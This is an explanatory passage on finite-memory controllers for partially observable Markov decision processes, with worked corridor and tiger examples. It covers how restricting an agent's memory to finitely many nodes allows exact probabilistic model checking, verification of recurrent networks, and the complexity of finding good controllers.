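# Restricting an agent's memory to make its policy verifiable

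## What is a finite-memory policy, and why limit an agent's memory?

A finite-memory policy is a rule for choosing actions in which the agent's memory is always in one of a fixed, finite number of states. Control engineers and computer scientists study such policies for agents that perceive their surroundings imperfectly, such as a robot that sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. Something such an agent saw ten minutes ago may affect what it should do now, and in general the best policy depends on everything the agent has seen and done.

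A policy that can respond differently to every possible past is hard to examine because the number of possible pasts grows without limit. A finite-memory policy instead gives the agent a small number of memory states and a fixed table that determines, for each memory state and each thing the agent might see, what to do and which memory state to enter next. The agent may perform worse because it must treat pasts that lead to the same memory state alike. But if the designer has a correct probabilistic model of the world, the agent and the world together form a finite system, and a program can compute exactly how often the agent reaches its goal or enters an unsafe state.

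### Acting in a world seen only in part

The standard model for such agents is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has finite sets of states, actions and observations. The initial state is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. At each step the world is in a state s, which is hidden from the agent. The agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s), takes an action a and collects a reward r(s, a). The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action.

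For example, an agent walks down a corridor to a junction, where a reward lies in the left or right arm with equal probability. On the way, the agent passes three cues, labelled first, second and third. Each cue points to the correct arm with probability 0.8, independently of the others. At the junction, no cue is visible, and the agent must turn left or right. The hidden part of the state is which arm holds the reward. There are seven possible observations, because each of the three labelled cues can point either way and the junction always looks the same. A correct turn earns a reward of 1 and a wrong turn earns 0.

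The *history* at time t is everything the agent has observed and done so far: o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on up to the current observation. A *policy* maps histories to actions, possibly at random. Its *value* is the expected total reward or the probability of reaching a goal. In the corridor, both equal the success rate. When a task has no fixed end, researchers usually multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, to keep the total finite.

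Histories are unwieldy. With two actions and two observations there are already more than 10³⁰ of them after fifty steps. Fortunately an agent that knows the model can replace the history with a *belief*, the probability distribution over hidden states given that history. Suppose the belief is b, the agent takes action a, and it then observes o′. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o′ | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o′ | b, a)

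The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state. The factor O(o′ | s′) adjusts that prediction for the new observation, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1. In the corridor, the belief that the reward is on the right starts at 0.5. A first cue pointing right raises it to 0.8. A second cue pointing right raises it to 16/17, or about 0.94, while one pointing left returns it to 0.5.

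Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that an agent with the correct belief can act optimally on that belief alone, because no further detail of its past would add information about the current state. Keeping only the most probable state would not be enough. A robot unsure whether it is in a corner on one floor or the same corner on another should perhaps look for a landmark, but a single best guess gives it no reason to.

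Beliefs, however, are lists of real numbers, and they can keep taking new values for as long as the agent runs. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four squares in which one is the goal and the other three look alike. Each move fails one time in ten. If an agent assigns equal probability to the three ordinary squares and moves east without finding the goal, the probabilities become 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After another such move, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. None of these probabilities ever drops to zero. An agent that tracks its belief exactly may therefore need unlimited memory, even in a world with four states.

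### Controllers

A finite-state controller, here just *controller*, replaces the belief with a marker that sits on one of finitely many *memory nodes*. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2017) defines it as a tuple of four parts, which can be written (N, n₀, α, η):

- N is the finite set of memory nodes.
- n₀ is the node where the controller starts.
- α is the action rule: α(a | n, o) is the probability of taking action a at node n after observation o.
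- η is the memory update: η(n′ | n, o, a) is the probability of moving to node n′ after that observation and action.

To run a controller, the agent looks up its current node and observation in a table, acts, and moves to the next node. This requires no probability calculation and no model of the world. A controller with B bits of memory can have at most 2^B nodes. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff, 2026) defines the value lost to this limit, called the *memory gap* or D(B), as the value of the best unrestricted policy minus that of the best policy with B bits. The paper's definition lets the rules α and η change with time, whereas an ordinary controller uses the same two rules throughout.

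Authors differ on whether the action may depend on the current observation. In a *Mealy* controller, the form just defined, the action depends on both the node and the observation. In a *Moore* controller, it depends on the node alone, and the observation affects only which node comes next. *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) uses the Moore form. Amato, Bonet and Zilberstein showed in *Finite-State Controllers Based on Mealy Machines for Centralized and Decentralized POMDPs* that Mealy controllers are more powerful. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) chose them in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* because they need fewer nodes. Since a given number of nodes means something different in each form, node counts below refer to the Mealy form.

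A *memoryless* policy is a controller with one node. It acts only on the current observation, so a robot following one does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Kaelbling and colleagues note that random choice helps a little, because a memoryless policy with fixed responses tends to get stuck in loops. In Moore form, however, even a memoryless policy needs one node per observation, according to *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (2013).

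A *window* policy chooses each action based on the last L observations and actions. It is also a controller, with a node for each possible content of the window, but its memory update is fixed in advance. At each step, it drops the oldest entry and adds the newest.

### How much one more node is worth

In the corridor each memory size has a best success rate that a reader can work out by hand.

With one node, the agent can choose a turn based only on its current view of the junction, which is the same whichever side the reward is on. Whether it always turns left, always turns right or tosses a coin, its success rate is 0.5.

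With two nodes, the agent can do much better. After the first cue, the node records which way that cue pointed. After the second, the agent has seen one of four pairs of cues, but two nodes can separate these pairs into only two groups. The best split puts the pair in which both cues pointed right in one group and the other three pairs in the other. If both cues pointed right, the odds are 16 to 1 that the reward is on the right. A third cue pointing left only lowers those odds to 4 to 1, so the agent should turn right regardless. Otherwise, the odds that the reward is on the right are 3 to 8. A third cue pointing right raises them to 3 to 2, and one pointing left lowers them to 3 to 32, so the agent should follow the third cue. One node then records "turn right" and the other "turn left", and the agent carries the decision to the junction.

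Under this rule, the agent turns right if the first two cues both pointed right or if the third did. When the reward is on the right, the agent fails only if at least one of the first two cues pointed left (probability 1 − 0.64 = 0.36) and the third also pointed left (probability 0.2), so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.928. When the reward is on the left, it succeeds if at least one of the first two cues pointed left (probability 1 − 0.04 = 0.96) and the third also pointed left (probability 0.8), which gives 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.768. The average of the two is 0.848.

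The mirror-image rule, which singles out the pair "both left", does equally well. Every other way of splitting the four pairs yields 0.8, no better than obeying only the third cue. Randomising cannot help, because in this corridor a randomised controller's success rate is a weighted average of the success rates of deterministic controllers.

With three nodes, the agent can record whether none, one or both of the first two cues pointed right. The third cue then determines the majority. A majority of the cues is correct when all three are, with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, or when exactly two are, with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, for a total of 0.896. No policy can do better with any amount of memory, because the cues are equally reliable and the belief always assigns higher probability to the side that most of them indicate.

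| Memory nodes | Bits needed | Best rule at the junction | Success rate | Shortfall from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Any fixed or random guess | 0.5 | 0.396 |
| 2 | 1 | Right if the first two cues both said right, or the third did | 0.848 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 2 | Follow the majority | 0.896 | 0 |

The performance gap between two nodes and three comes entirely from the cue sequence left, left, right, where the majority rule turns left and the two-node rule turns right. That sequence has probability 0.128 when the reward is on the left and 0.032 when it is on the right, and the gap is half the difference, 0.048.

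These figures depend on the cues being labeled. Each observation reveals which cue it is, so the controller can treat the second cue differently from the third without using nodes to count. The figures also depend on the controller's form. In Moore form, "walk on", "turn left" and "turn right" each need their own node, so the controller needs four nodes to reach 0.848 and five to reach 0.896.

The two-node rule succeeds more often when the reward is on the right than when it is on the left. A designer who required a success rate of at least 0.8 on each side would have to reject it, despite its higher average, but could accept the rule that repeats the third cue. Which small controller is best depends on the *specification*, the precise requirement that the behaviour has to meet.

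A window uses the same memory less efficiently than a controller. Counting the current observation, a window of length two holds the third cue at the junction and gives 0.8, while the best two-node controller gives 0.848. A window of length three adds the second cue but still gives 0.8, because two cues that disagree cancel out. A window of length four reaches 0.896, but it must distinguish eight sequences of cues, while a controller needs only three nodes to do as well.

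Kutay and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can occur at every memory size from three bits up. In their model, a packet carries a hidden label, 0 or 1, which the environment redraws from time to time. At each step the agent sees the packet's age and a noisy reading of the label, then guesses the label. A controller that counts the 1s since the last redraw needs 2^B nodes, where B is the memory size in bits, and is optimal among all policies. A controller that keeps the last B readings does strictly worse. With three bits, the sequences 0000001 and 1110001 look the same to this second controller because they match in the current reading and the three stored ones, yet the best guess is 0 for the first sequence and 1 for the second.

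### Where the idea came from

Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, set out the general framework for a finite set of states. Edward Sondik took it up in his 1971 doctoral thesis, to which Lusena, Li and colleagues (2013), in *My Brain is Full*, trace the first finite-memory policies. (The date is that of an online copy; the paper itself dates from 1999.)

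Sondik's work shows how a controller can come from a calculation over beliefs. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), he and Richard Smallwood proved that with finitely many steps left, the best achievable value is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief. Each linear piece belongs to one conditional plan, so the space of beliefs divides into finitely many regions, each with one plan. Sondik extended the analysis to tasks that never end in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978), where he introduced "finitely transient" policies, a class with a finite description. If all the beliefs in one region lead, after the same action and observation, into the same next region, the agent can forget its exact belief and track only the region, so the regions serve as the controller's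 memory nodes.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has since become a standard example. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a reward behind the other. The agent receives 10 for opening the reward's door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. After a door opens, the tiger moves to a random side. The calculation runs over a continuum of beliefs, but it produces a small graph in which the agent listens until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, then opens the opposite door. This requires a tally with five values. With noisier observations, correct with probability only 0.65, the lead has to reach five and the tally needs eleven values. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no way to bound the size of the optimal graph in advance from the size of the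 problem.

Sandell (1974), in *Control of Finite-State, Finite-Memory Stochastic Systems*, started from the memory limit itself. He was interested in large engineering systems where several controllers act on different information. He found that the usual method, stochastic dynamic programming, no longer applies because it works backwards from the last step, and he recast the task as an equivalent deterministic problem. In the corridor, for example, what the agent should record after the second cue depends on how it will use the record after the third, and vice versa, so neither rule can be settled first. Sandell's closing example was a test between two hypotheses with a single bit of memory, and his analysis led to strategies he called "non-obvious, but intuitively desirable".

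In the late 1990s researchers began to search among controllers directly. Lusena and colleagues describe how Eric Hansen's 1998 algorithms improved an existing controller by adding, changing and pruning nodes. Lusena's group fixed the number of memory states beforehand and determined how to use them with a search program. They observed that a controller with k memory states amounts to a memoryless policy in a larger POMDP, whose states are pairs of a world state and a memory state.

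### Three separate gains

These papers mostly limit memory to make planning feasible. But a memory limit might have three different benefits: exact verification, an easier search for a good policy, and behaviour that people can understand. An argument for one benefit does not automatically support the others.

Exact verification needs the memory to be finite. In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) describe how a program can check a probabilistic model against requirements written in a formal logic of time. A requirement might typically be that a robot reach its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8. Once a designer fixes a controller, the pairs of world state and memory node form a finite Markov chain, which the program can analyse. Hudák and colleagues contrast this with recurrent neural networks, whose memory is a vector of real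 numbers. Computing the value of such a network exactly is intractable in general, so engineers estimate it by simulation, which can miss rare events. A failure with probability one in ten thousand has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a thousand simulated runs. For verification, the number of memory nodes matters only because it affects how much computation is needed. Twenty bits of memory allow about a million nodes, which a program may still be able to analyse if the world model is small.

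It is less clear that limiting memory makes a good policy easier to find. Lusena and colleagues report that a memory limit lowers the worst-case difficulty of finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps from PSPACE-hard to NP-hard. Computer scientists believe NP-hardness is the milder of the two, but no fast method is known for NP-hard problems either. In experiments on ten small POMDPs, however, their search programs were more likely to find an optimal policy when they had more memory than such a policy needs. A tight limit leaves fewer policies to search, but it can also make the good ones harder to reach by small improvements.

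How easily a person can understand a controller depends on more than its number of nodes. The tiger problem with poor hearing needs a tally more than twice as long as the original, but someone who understands the rule for a lead of two will immediately understand the rule for a lead of five. In the corridor, the smaller controller is actually harder to understand. The three-node controller follows the majority, which is easy to state and remember, but explaining why the two-node controller should turn right after seeing left, left, right takes a paragraph of calculating odds.

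## Why does a memory limit make behaviour checkable?

A controller and its world form a finite Markov chain, a system that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. Each state of the chain pairs a world state with a memory node, and the current pair determines the probabilities of the next pair, regardless of what happened before. A program can calculate the chain's behaviour by solving linear equations.

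### Building the product chain

The states of this *product chain* are the pairs (s, n). Suppose the current pair is (s, n). The world produces observation o with probability O(o | s). The controller then takes action a with probability α(a | n, o) and moves to node n′ with probability η(n′ | n, o, a), while the world moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). Multiplying these four numbers, and adding up over every observation and action that could come in between, gives the probability of going from one pair to another:

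P(s′, n′ | s, n) = Σₒ Σₐ O(o | s) · α(a | n, o) · η(n′ | n, o, a) · T(s′ | s, a)

Nothing on the right-hand side refers to an earlier step. The average reward at a pair has the same ingredients:

R(s, n) = Σₒ Σₐ O(o | s) · α(a | n, o) · r(s, a)

The value of being at a pair is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the chain goes next:

V(s, n) = R(s, n) + γ · Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) · V(s′, n′)

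where the sum runs over all pairs (s′, n′). There is one such equation for each pair and one unknown for each pair, so the program faces |S| · |N| linear equations in |S| · |N| unknowns. A discount factor below 1 guarantees exactly one solution. The value of the whole controller is the average of V(s, n₀) over the possible initial states s. Hudák and colleagues use the same construction without discounting, for tasks that end when the agent reaches a target.

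Solving the system by ordinary elimination takes on the order of (|S| · |N|)³ operations, which is impractical for a million pairs. But most pairs lead to only a few others in one step. Iterative methods take advantage of this by sweeping through the equations repeatedly, with the number of operations per sweep proportional to the number of possible transitions. With a million pairs and ten successors each, a sweep takes about ten million multiplications, which a computer can do in less than a second.

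### From equations to specifications

A designer who cares about safety wants to know how likely the agent is to enter a bad state. Let x(s, n) be the probability that a run from the pair (s, n) ever does so. It is 1 at bad states and 0 at pairs from which no path leads to a bad state. At every other pair it is the average over the next step:

x(s, n) = Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) · x(s′, n′)

The program first has to search the chain as a graph to find the pairs whose value is zero. Otherwise, a harmless pair that leads only back to itself would give the equation x = x, which any number satisfies.

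A *model checker* is a program that automates all this. PRISM and Storm are two widely used ones for probabilistic systems. The user supplies a model and a specification, and the checker builds the chain, searches the graph and solves the equations. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, such tools most often use value iteration. For reachability, this method sets x to zero everywhere except at the bad states, then applies the equation above repeatedly. After k rounds, x is the probability of reaching a bad state within k steps, which rises towards the true answer as k grows. A careless stopping rule can therefore produce a risk estimate that is slightly too low, though some newer variants guarantee the accuracy of the result. In practice, "exact" checking means accurate to within a tolerance that the user can choose.

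Specifications are written in formal languages. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) expresses bounds on the probability of events. For example, P≤0.1 [F crash] means "the probability of eventually crashing is at most 0.1". Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes what must happen in a single run, using operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always", which can be nested. PRISM's language combines elements of both and adds expected rewards.

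Nesting allows requirements that no single target state can express. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use one in which a robot must travel back and forth between two places forever without hitting an obstacle. To check it, the checker translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks which parts of the requirement are still outstanding during a run. The chain's states become triples of world state, memory node and automaton state. Every run of a finite chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it visits each state in that set again and again. The checker works out which of these sets satisfy the formula, which leaves the simpler problem of computing the probability of reaching one of them.

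The translation can require a lot of computation, because the size of the automaton may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But the computation grows only polynomially with the size of the model, and simple requirements like "never crash" need no automaton.

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a requirement without a time limit. A robot on a grid of twelve cells sees only the colour of its cell, and each move fails with probability 0.1, leaving it in place. A controller with four nodes sends the robot right three times, then up and down between two safe cells. The controller changes node whether or not a move succeeds, so its count can get ahead of the robot, and the product chain includes these mismatched pairs of node and cell. All three moves succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and the robot then stays safe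 for ever. Simulated runs cannot establish that it stays safe for ever, because they are finite, but checking that no transition in the chain leads out of the two cells does.

### Checking the corridor controllers

In the corridor with three cues, suppose the designer requires that the agent enter the wrong arm with probability at most 0.12. The world has eight states before the turn (two reward sides times four places) and two afterwards, "correct" and "wrong", so the product chain has at most 20 pairs of world state and controller node for the two-node controller and 30 for the three-node controller.

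The three-node controller can use its nodes 0, 1 and 2 to count the cues that have pointed right. After the third cue, it moves to node 2 if the majority pointed right and to node 0 otherwise. At the junction, it turns right from node 2 and left from node 0. The table gives the solution of the equations when the reward is on the right. Each entry is the probability that an agent arriving at that place with that node ends in the wrong arm. A dash marks a combination of place and node that never occurs.

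| Place | Node 0 | Node 1 | Node 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 1 | – | 0 |
| Third cue | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second cue | 0.36 | 0.04 | – |
| First cue | 0.104 | – | – |

Each row is calculated from the one above it. For instance, an agent that reaches the second cue with node 0 has seen one misleading cue. The second cue points right with probability 0.8, leaving a 0.2 risk of failure, and left with probability 0.2, making failure certain. The agent's risk at this point is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. The bottom row gives an overall risk of 0.104, which by symmetry is the same when the reward is on the left, so the three-node controller passes.

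A memory limit lets the designer find out whether a policy is acceptable, but it does not make the policy acceptable. The two-node controller has a success rate of 0.848, so it errs with probability 0.152 and fails. It is no harder to check than the better controller. An agent that tosses a coin at the junction is even easier to check, and its risk is 0.5.

Since the solution covers every pair, a failed check also shows where the problem is. Carr and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts in one of three places that look alike and must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds from only one of them, so it reaches the goal with probability 1/3. The check identifies the other two places as critical. With a second node, the controller can alternate between up and down, and it then meets the specification.

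### How big the chain gets

When a chain is too large, the cause is usually the number of states in the task rather than the number of nodes in the memory. In one family of tasks from Carr and colleagues, a robot has to cross a square grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. A grid with c cells on each side has c⁴ states, because each state records the positions of both the robot and the obstacle. Doubling the side multiplies the number of states by 16, whereas doubling the number of nodes only doubles the number of state-node pairs. On the 10 × 10 grid, the chain had 475,053 states with a hand-designed two-node memory and 1,900,197 with eight nodes. The probability of reaching the goal safely was 0.83 in both cases, so the extra memory here only made the calculation longer.

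Checking can take a very small share of the running time. On the 5 × 5 grid, the model checker used about two of the procedure's 312 seconds. Most of the rest was spent training a neural network and turning it into a controller. On the 40 × 40 grid, however, the procedure exceeded its limit of 100,000 seconds, mainly because building and checking the chain took so long. Hudák and colleagues checked three-node controllers in models with up to 520,000 states, so the chains had up to about 1.5 million pairs.

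These sizes suit a grid world or a network protocol better than a busy street. The chain also describes the model, so an error in the model carries over into every probability the checker computes.

### Policies with unlimited memory

If a policy can respond to its whole history, the same construction needs pairs (s, h) of a world state and a history. Chakraborty and colleagues define the chain this way, and it is infinite because every step makes the history longer. No pair recurs, so there is no finite system of equations to solve. A designer can limit the chain to a fixed number of steps, but the number of histories grows exponentially with that limit. The infinite chain reduces to a finite one only when the policy treats most histories alike, that is, when a controller could have produced the same behaviour.

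Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy avoids bad states forever with probability above some threshold, then some controller with finite memory does too. For this kind of requirement, a designer therefore loses nothing in principle by considering only finite-memory controllers. However, the theorem doesn't limit how many nodes the controller needs, and no general formula can give such a limit. If one could, a program could check every controller up to that size and so decide whether a safe enough policy exists, which is known to be undecidable.

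If a policy can be any computer program, no algorithm can correctly determine for every agent whether it will ever act unsafely. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. For any program M, we can build an agent that runs M in the background, one instruction per time step. The agent takes a safe action at each step until M halts, and then takes an unsafe one. It therefore acts unsafely at some point exactly when M halts, so a checker that was right about every such agent would solve the halting problem.

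Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, is more general. It concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it.

People sometimes read these theorems as showing that nobody can verify a complex agent. They show much less than that:

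- They rule out one method that works for all programs. A particular program may have a short proof of safety, and a checker that may answer "unknown" can be right whenever it does commit itself.
- Rice's theorem is about behaviour and not about how a program is written. Anyone can count the nodes in a controller's table.
- If the program has a time limit for each action and the world model is finite, a checker can settle any question about the first hundred steps by trying every possible history. This may take far too long, but it is not impossible.
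- Both theorems assume unlimited memory. A deterministic program with B bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^B configurations, so within 2^B steps it either halts or repeats one and loops for ever.

A memory limit is therefore one way to avoid the limits set by the theorems. Another is to write the program together with its proof. Every real computer also has finite memory, so the theorems don't rule out checking its behaviour, but a computer with B bits of memory has 2^B possible memory states, which is too many to check in practice.

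### Checking a recurrent network directly

A recurrent neural network, the usual choice for a learned policy with memory, keeps that memory in a list of numbers called its hidden state. With 64 hidden values of 32 bits each, it has 2,048 bits of memory and up to 2^2048 memory states, a number with 617 digits. Even 64 values is modest for such a network, and Hudák and colleagues use that many, in a memory layer of 32 units with two numbers each. In principle the network is a controller with a product chain, but no computer could store a chain that large.

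The remaining option is simulation, which Hudák and colleagues used to estimate the value of their network from 512 episodes, typically cut off after 600 steps. If 512 runs produce no failures, an engineer can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 0.6 per cent. Ruling out rates above one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A fast simulator can run that many, so simulation is reasonable for moderate risks over a limited time.

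Some researchers try to prove facts about the network itself. The oldest general approach is *unrolling*, which Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) describe in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*. Unrolling makes one copy of the network for each time step and feeds the memory of each copy into the next. The result is a network without memory, for which verification tools already exist. For n memory units and t steps, unrolling adds (t − 1) · n nodes, and the difficulty of verification grows exponentially with the size of the network. The first tool to apply unrolling to agents, from 2019, also needs a world model made of linear pieces, according to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023).

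*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) compares that tool with two later methods. The test agent steers a simulated moon lander in wind, using a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. Each method has to determine whether the lander's tilt will be below 9 degrees after a given number of steps, whatever the wind does. One of the later methods encodes the network's equations directly instead of unrolling it. The other, which Hosseini and colleagues developed, also computes rough bounds on each unit beforehand so that the solver has fewer cases to consider.

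| Steps after the start | Unrolling | Direct encoding | Direct encoding with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 437 s | 27 s | 14 s |
| 5 | 7,972 s | 80 s | 50 s |
| 6 | over 10,000 s | 100 s | 72 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 2,241 s | 553 s |

This is a large improvement, but ten steps is still short for an agent that may run for hundreds. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that, for this class of systems, questions about a fixed number of steps are always decidable, but questions without a time limit are undecidable in general. Their systems have real-valued states and memory, so the decidability result for finite memory does not apply to them.

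A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved in particular cases. In another experiment, the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. Hosseini and colleagues look for an *invariant*, a set of situations that contains every starting point and the system can never leave. If the pole is upright in every situation in the set, it stays upright forever. For a network with two layers of 16 units, their program proved this in under 12 seconds. For a network with one layer of 32 units, two of the four checks timed out. So a permanent guarantee does not strictly require a small discrete memory, but without one the designer cannot count on getting an answer.

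In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) avoid unrolling by computing the exact set of states the system can reach at each step. Describing this set requires a yes-or-no variable for every unit that might be either on or off, and these variables accumulate. Zhang and Xu therefore let the user cap the number of variables and approximate the remaining units. The approximate set always contains the true one, so a proof of safety remains valid, but a loose approximation may include bad states that the system never reaches.

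All these methods check whether something can happen at all. A designer who can tolerate a small risk needs to know how often it happens, and the product chain gives this frequency for a controller. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) study a related quantity. They consider the hidden states an agent could have when it arrives at a given place, and measure the share that would make it choose a bad action. They prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Their exact method took 223 seconds for a network with 4 hidden units on a 4 × 4 grid and 1,050 seconds for 8 units on an 8 × 8 grid. With 12 units on a 16 × 16 grid, it had not finished after 45 minutes.

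Marzari and Marchesini instead sample hidden states. Most hidden states never occur in practice, so they first train a classifier to recognise those that do. On the smallest grid, they estimated the bad share at 1.42 per cent, against an exact figure of 1.44, and the estimate took a few hundredths of a second once the classifier was ready. Without the classifier, the estimate was 23.87 per cent. The margin of error was one percentage point at 99 per cent confidence, but this holds only if the classifier is as accurate on newly sampled hidden states as on its test data. Halving the sampling error also takes four times as many samples, so the method is weakest for the rare failures that worry safety engineers most.

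### What the limit leaves complicated

Limiting an agent's memory does not simplify the rule that maps observations to actions. One of the pursuit tasks in Hudák and colleagues' experiments has 158,000 possible observations, so a controller with three nodes can have up to 474,000 rows in its table, each with probabilities for seven actions. The model checker can still handle this table because, for each world state, it uses only the rows for the observations that state can produce. The action rule could even be a large neural network without memory, which the checker would run once for each node and observation before building the chain.

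This works as long as the program can list the observations. A 10 × 10 pixel grey-scale image, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 2^800 different forms. An agent that sees through a camera may therefore be impractical to check exactly, even if it has only a single bit of memory, unless the designer has a model that reduces those images to a manageable number of cases.

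## How hard is it to find the best policy of a given size?

Checking a given controller takes time polynomial in the number of world states and memory nodes. Finding the best controller of the same size is much harder. The obvious method is to check every candidate, and the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of nodes. With two actions and ten observations, there are 1,024 deterministic controllers with one node, about 10¹² with two and about 2 × 10²³ with three. At a million checks per second, checking all the three-node controllers would take seven billion years.

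A large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. When an agent can see the state, the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, yet linear programming finds the best one in polynomial time. Such an agent can take whichever action is best in each state. An agent that cannot see the state must follow the same rule in all states that look alike, and an action that helps in one of them may do harm in another.

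### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions by how much time or memory an algorithm needs as the input grows. Here the question is whether some controller with at most k nodes meets a given threshold. Four classes matter, each of which contains the one before:

- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. If the controller has to be deterministic, the question above is in NP, because the controller itself serves as the proof.
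- ∃ℝ, named after the "existential theory of the reals", contains the questions that a program can quickly translate into another one: does a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers?
- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time.

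A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class translates quickly into it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers believe the same of NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. No algorithm can correctly answer every instance of an undecidable problem, even with unlimited time.

### Reaching a goal, with and without a memory limit

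Suppose the agent's task is to reach a goal state. A designer might want a policy that reaches it with probability 1 (*almost-sure* reachability), policies that come as close to 1 as anyone likes (*limit-sure*), or a policy that reaches it with probability at least some number such as 0.9 (*quantitative*). Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, settled the last open case in this comparison:

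| Requirement | Unrestricted policies | Fixed number of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Limit-sure | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| Quantitative | Undecidable | ∃ℝ-complete |

For unrestricted policies, even approximating the best achievable probability is undecidable. Fixing the memory size makes the problem decidable, but every problem in the right-hand column is still at least NP-hard.

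To reach a goal with probability 1 (almost-sure reachability), an unrestricted agent needs to know which states are possible, but not how probable each one is. A world with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 sets of possible states, and an algorithm can search all of them in exponential time. If a controller with a fixed number of nodes reaches the goal with probability 1, it still does so after the designer changes its action probabilities, as long as the same actions remain possible. The list of permitted actions and the rule for updating the memory are therefore a short proof that the controller reaches the goal, and a program can check this proof by searching a graph.

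Limit-sure reachability is different because there may be no best policy. Asadi and colleagues give an example in which the agent sees nothing and can either wait or commit. Committing in the initial state ends in failure. Waiting may move the world to a second state, where committing leads to the goal. If each wait in the initial state makes this move with probability 1/2, an agent that waits ten times and then commits succeeds with probability 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999. Waiting longer always improves the odds, but an agent that waits forever never succeeds.

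A deterministic controller needs 11 nodes to count to ten and then commit. A randomised controller needs only one node if, instead of counting, it commits with probability ε at each step. Its success rate is (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is also about 0.999 when ε is 0.0005, but it then takes 2,000 steps on average to commit.

As ε shrinks, the success rate approaches 1, but at ε = 0 it drops to 0. A short proof therefore has to describe how the policy approaches the limit. Asadi and colleagues do this by giving each action a rank, a whole number k, and letting the agent choose that action with probability proportional to εᵏ. Here waiting has rank 0 and committing has rank 1. They prove that if one-node policies can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1, policies of this form can too, with ranks short enough to write down. A polynomial-time program can then check the ranks without choosing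 a value for ε. For larger controllers, the short proof also includes the memory update, and the result still holds if the number of nodes grows polynomially with the size of the world.

Asadi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by building a world from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to assign "true" or "false" to each variable so that every clause in a list holds. A typical clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₄". In the world, the agent sees the variables of a randomly chosen clause one at a time, but it doesn't see which clause they come from or which of them follow a "not". It answers "true" or "false" for each variable, reaching the goal as soon as an answer makes the clause hold and failing if none of the three does. A deterministic one-node policy always gives the same answer for the same variable, so it amounts to an assignment. If some assignment satisfies all m clauses,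 the agent can succeed with probability 1. If none does, its success rate is at most 1 − 1/m. A fast method for finding good one-node policies would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

### How controllers turn into polynomials

In the quantitative problem, the exact probabilities matter. Suppose an agent has to pass through two places that look alike. It must go left at the first and right at the second, and a wrong turn ends in a trap. A one-node policy goes left with the same probability x in both places, so it succeeds with probability x(1 − x). If it always goes left or always goes right, it never succeeds. Its best option is to toss a fair coin at each place, which succeeds with probability 1/4. With two nodes, the agent can go left, change node and then go right, so it always succeeds.

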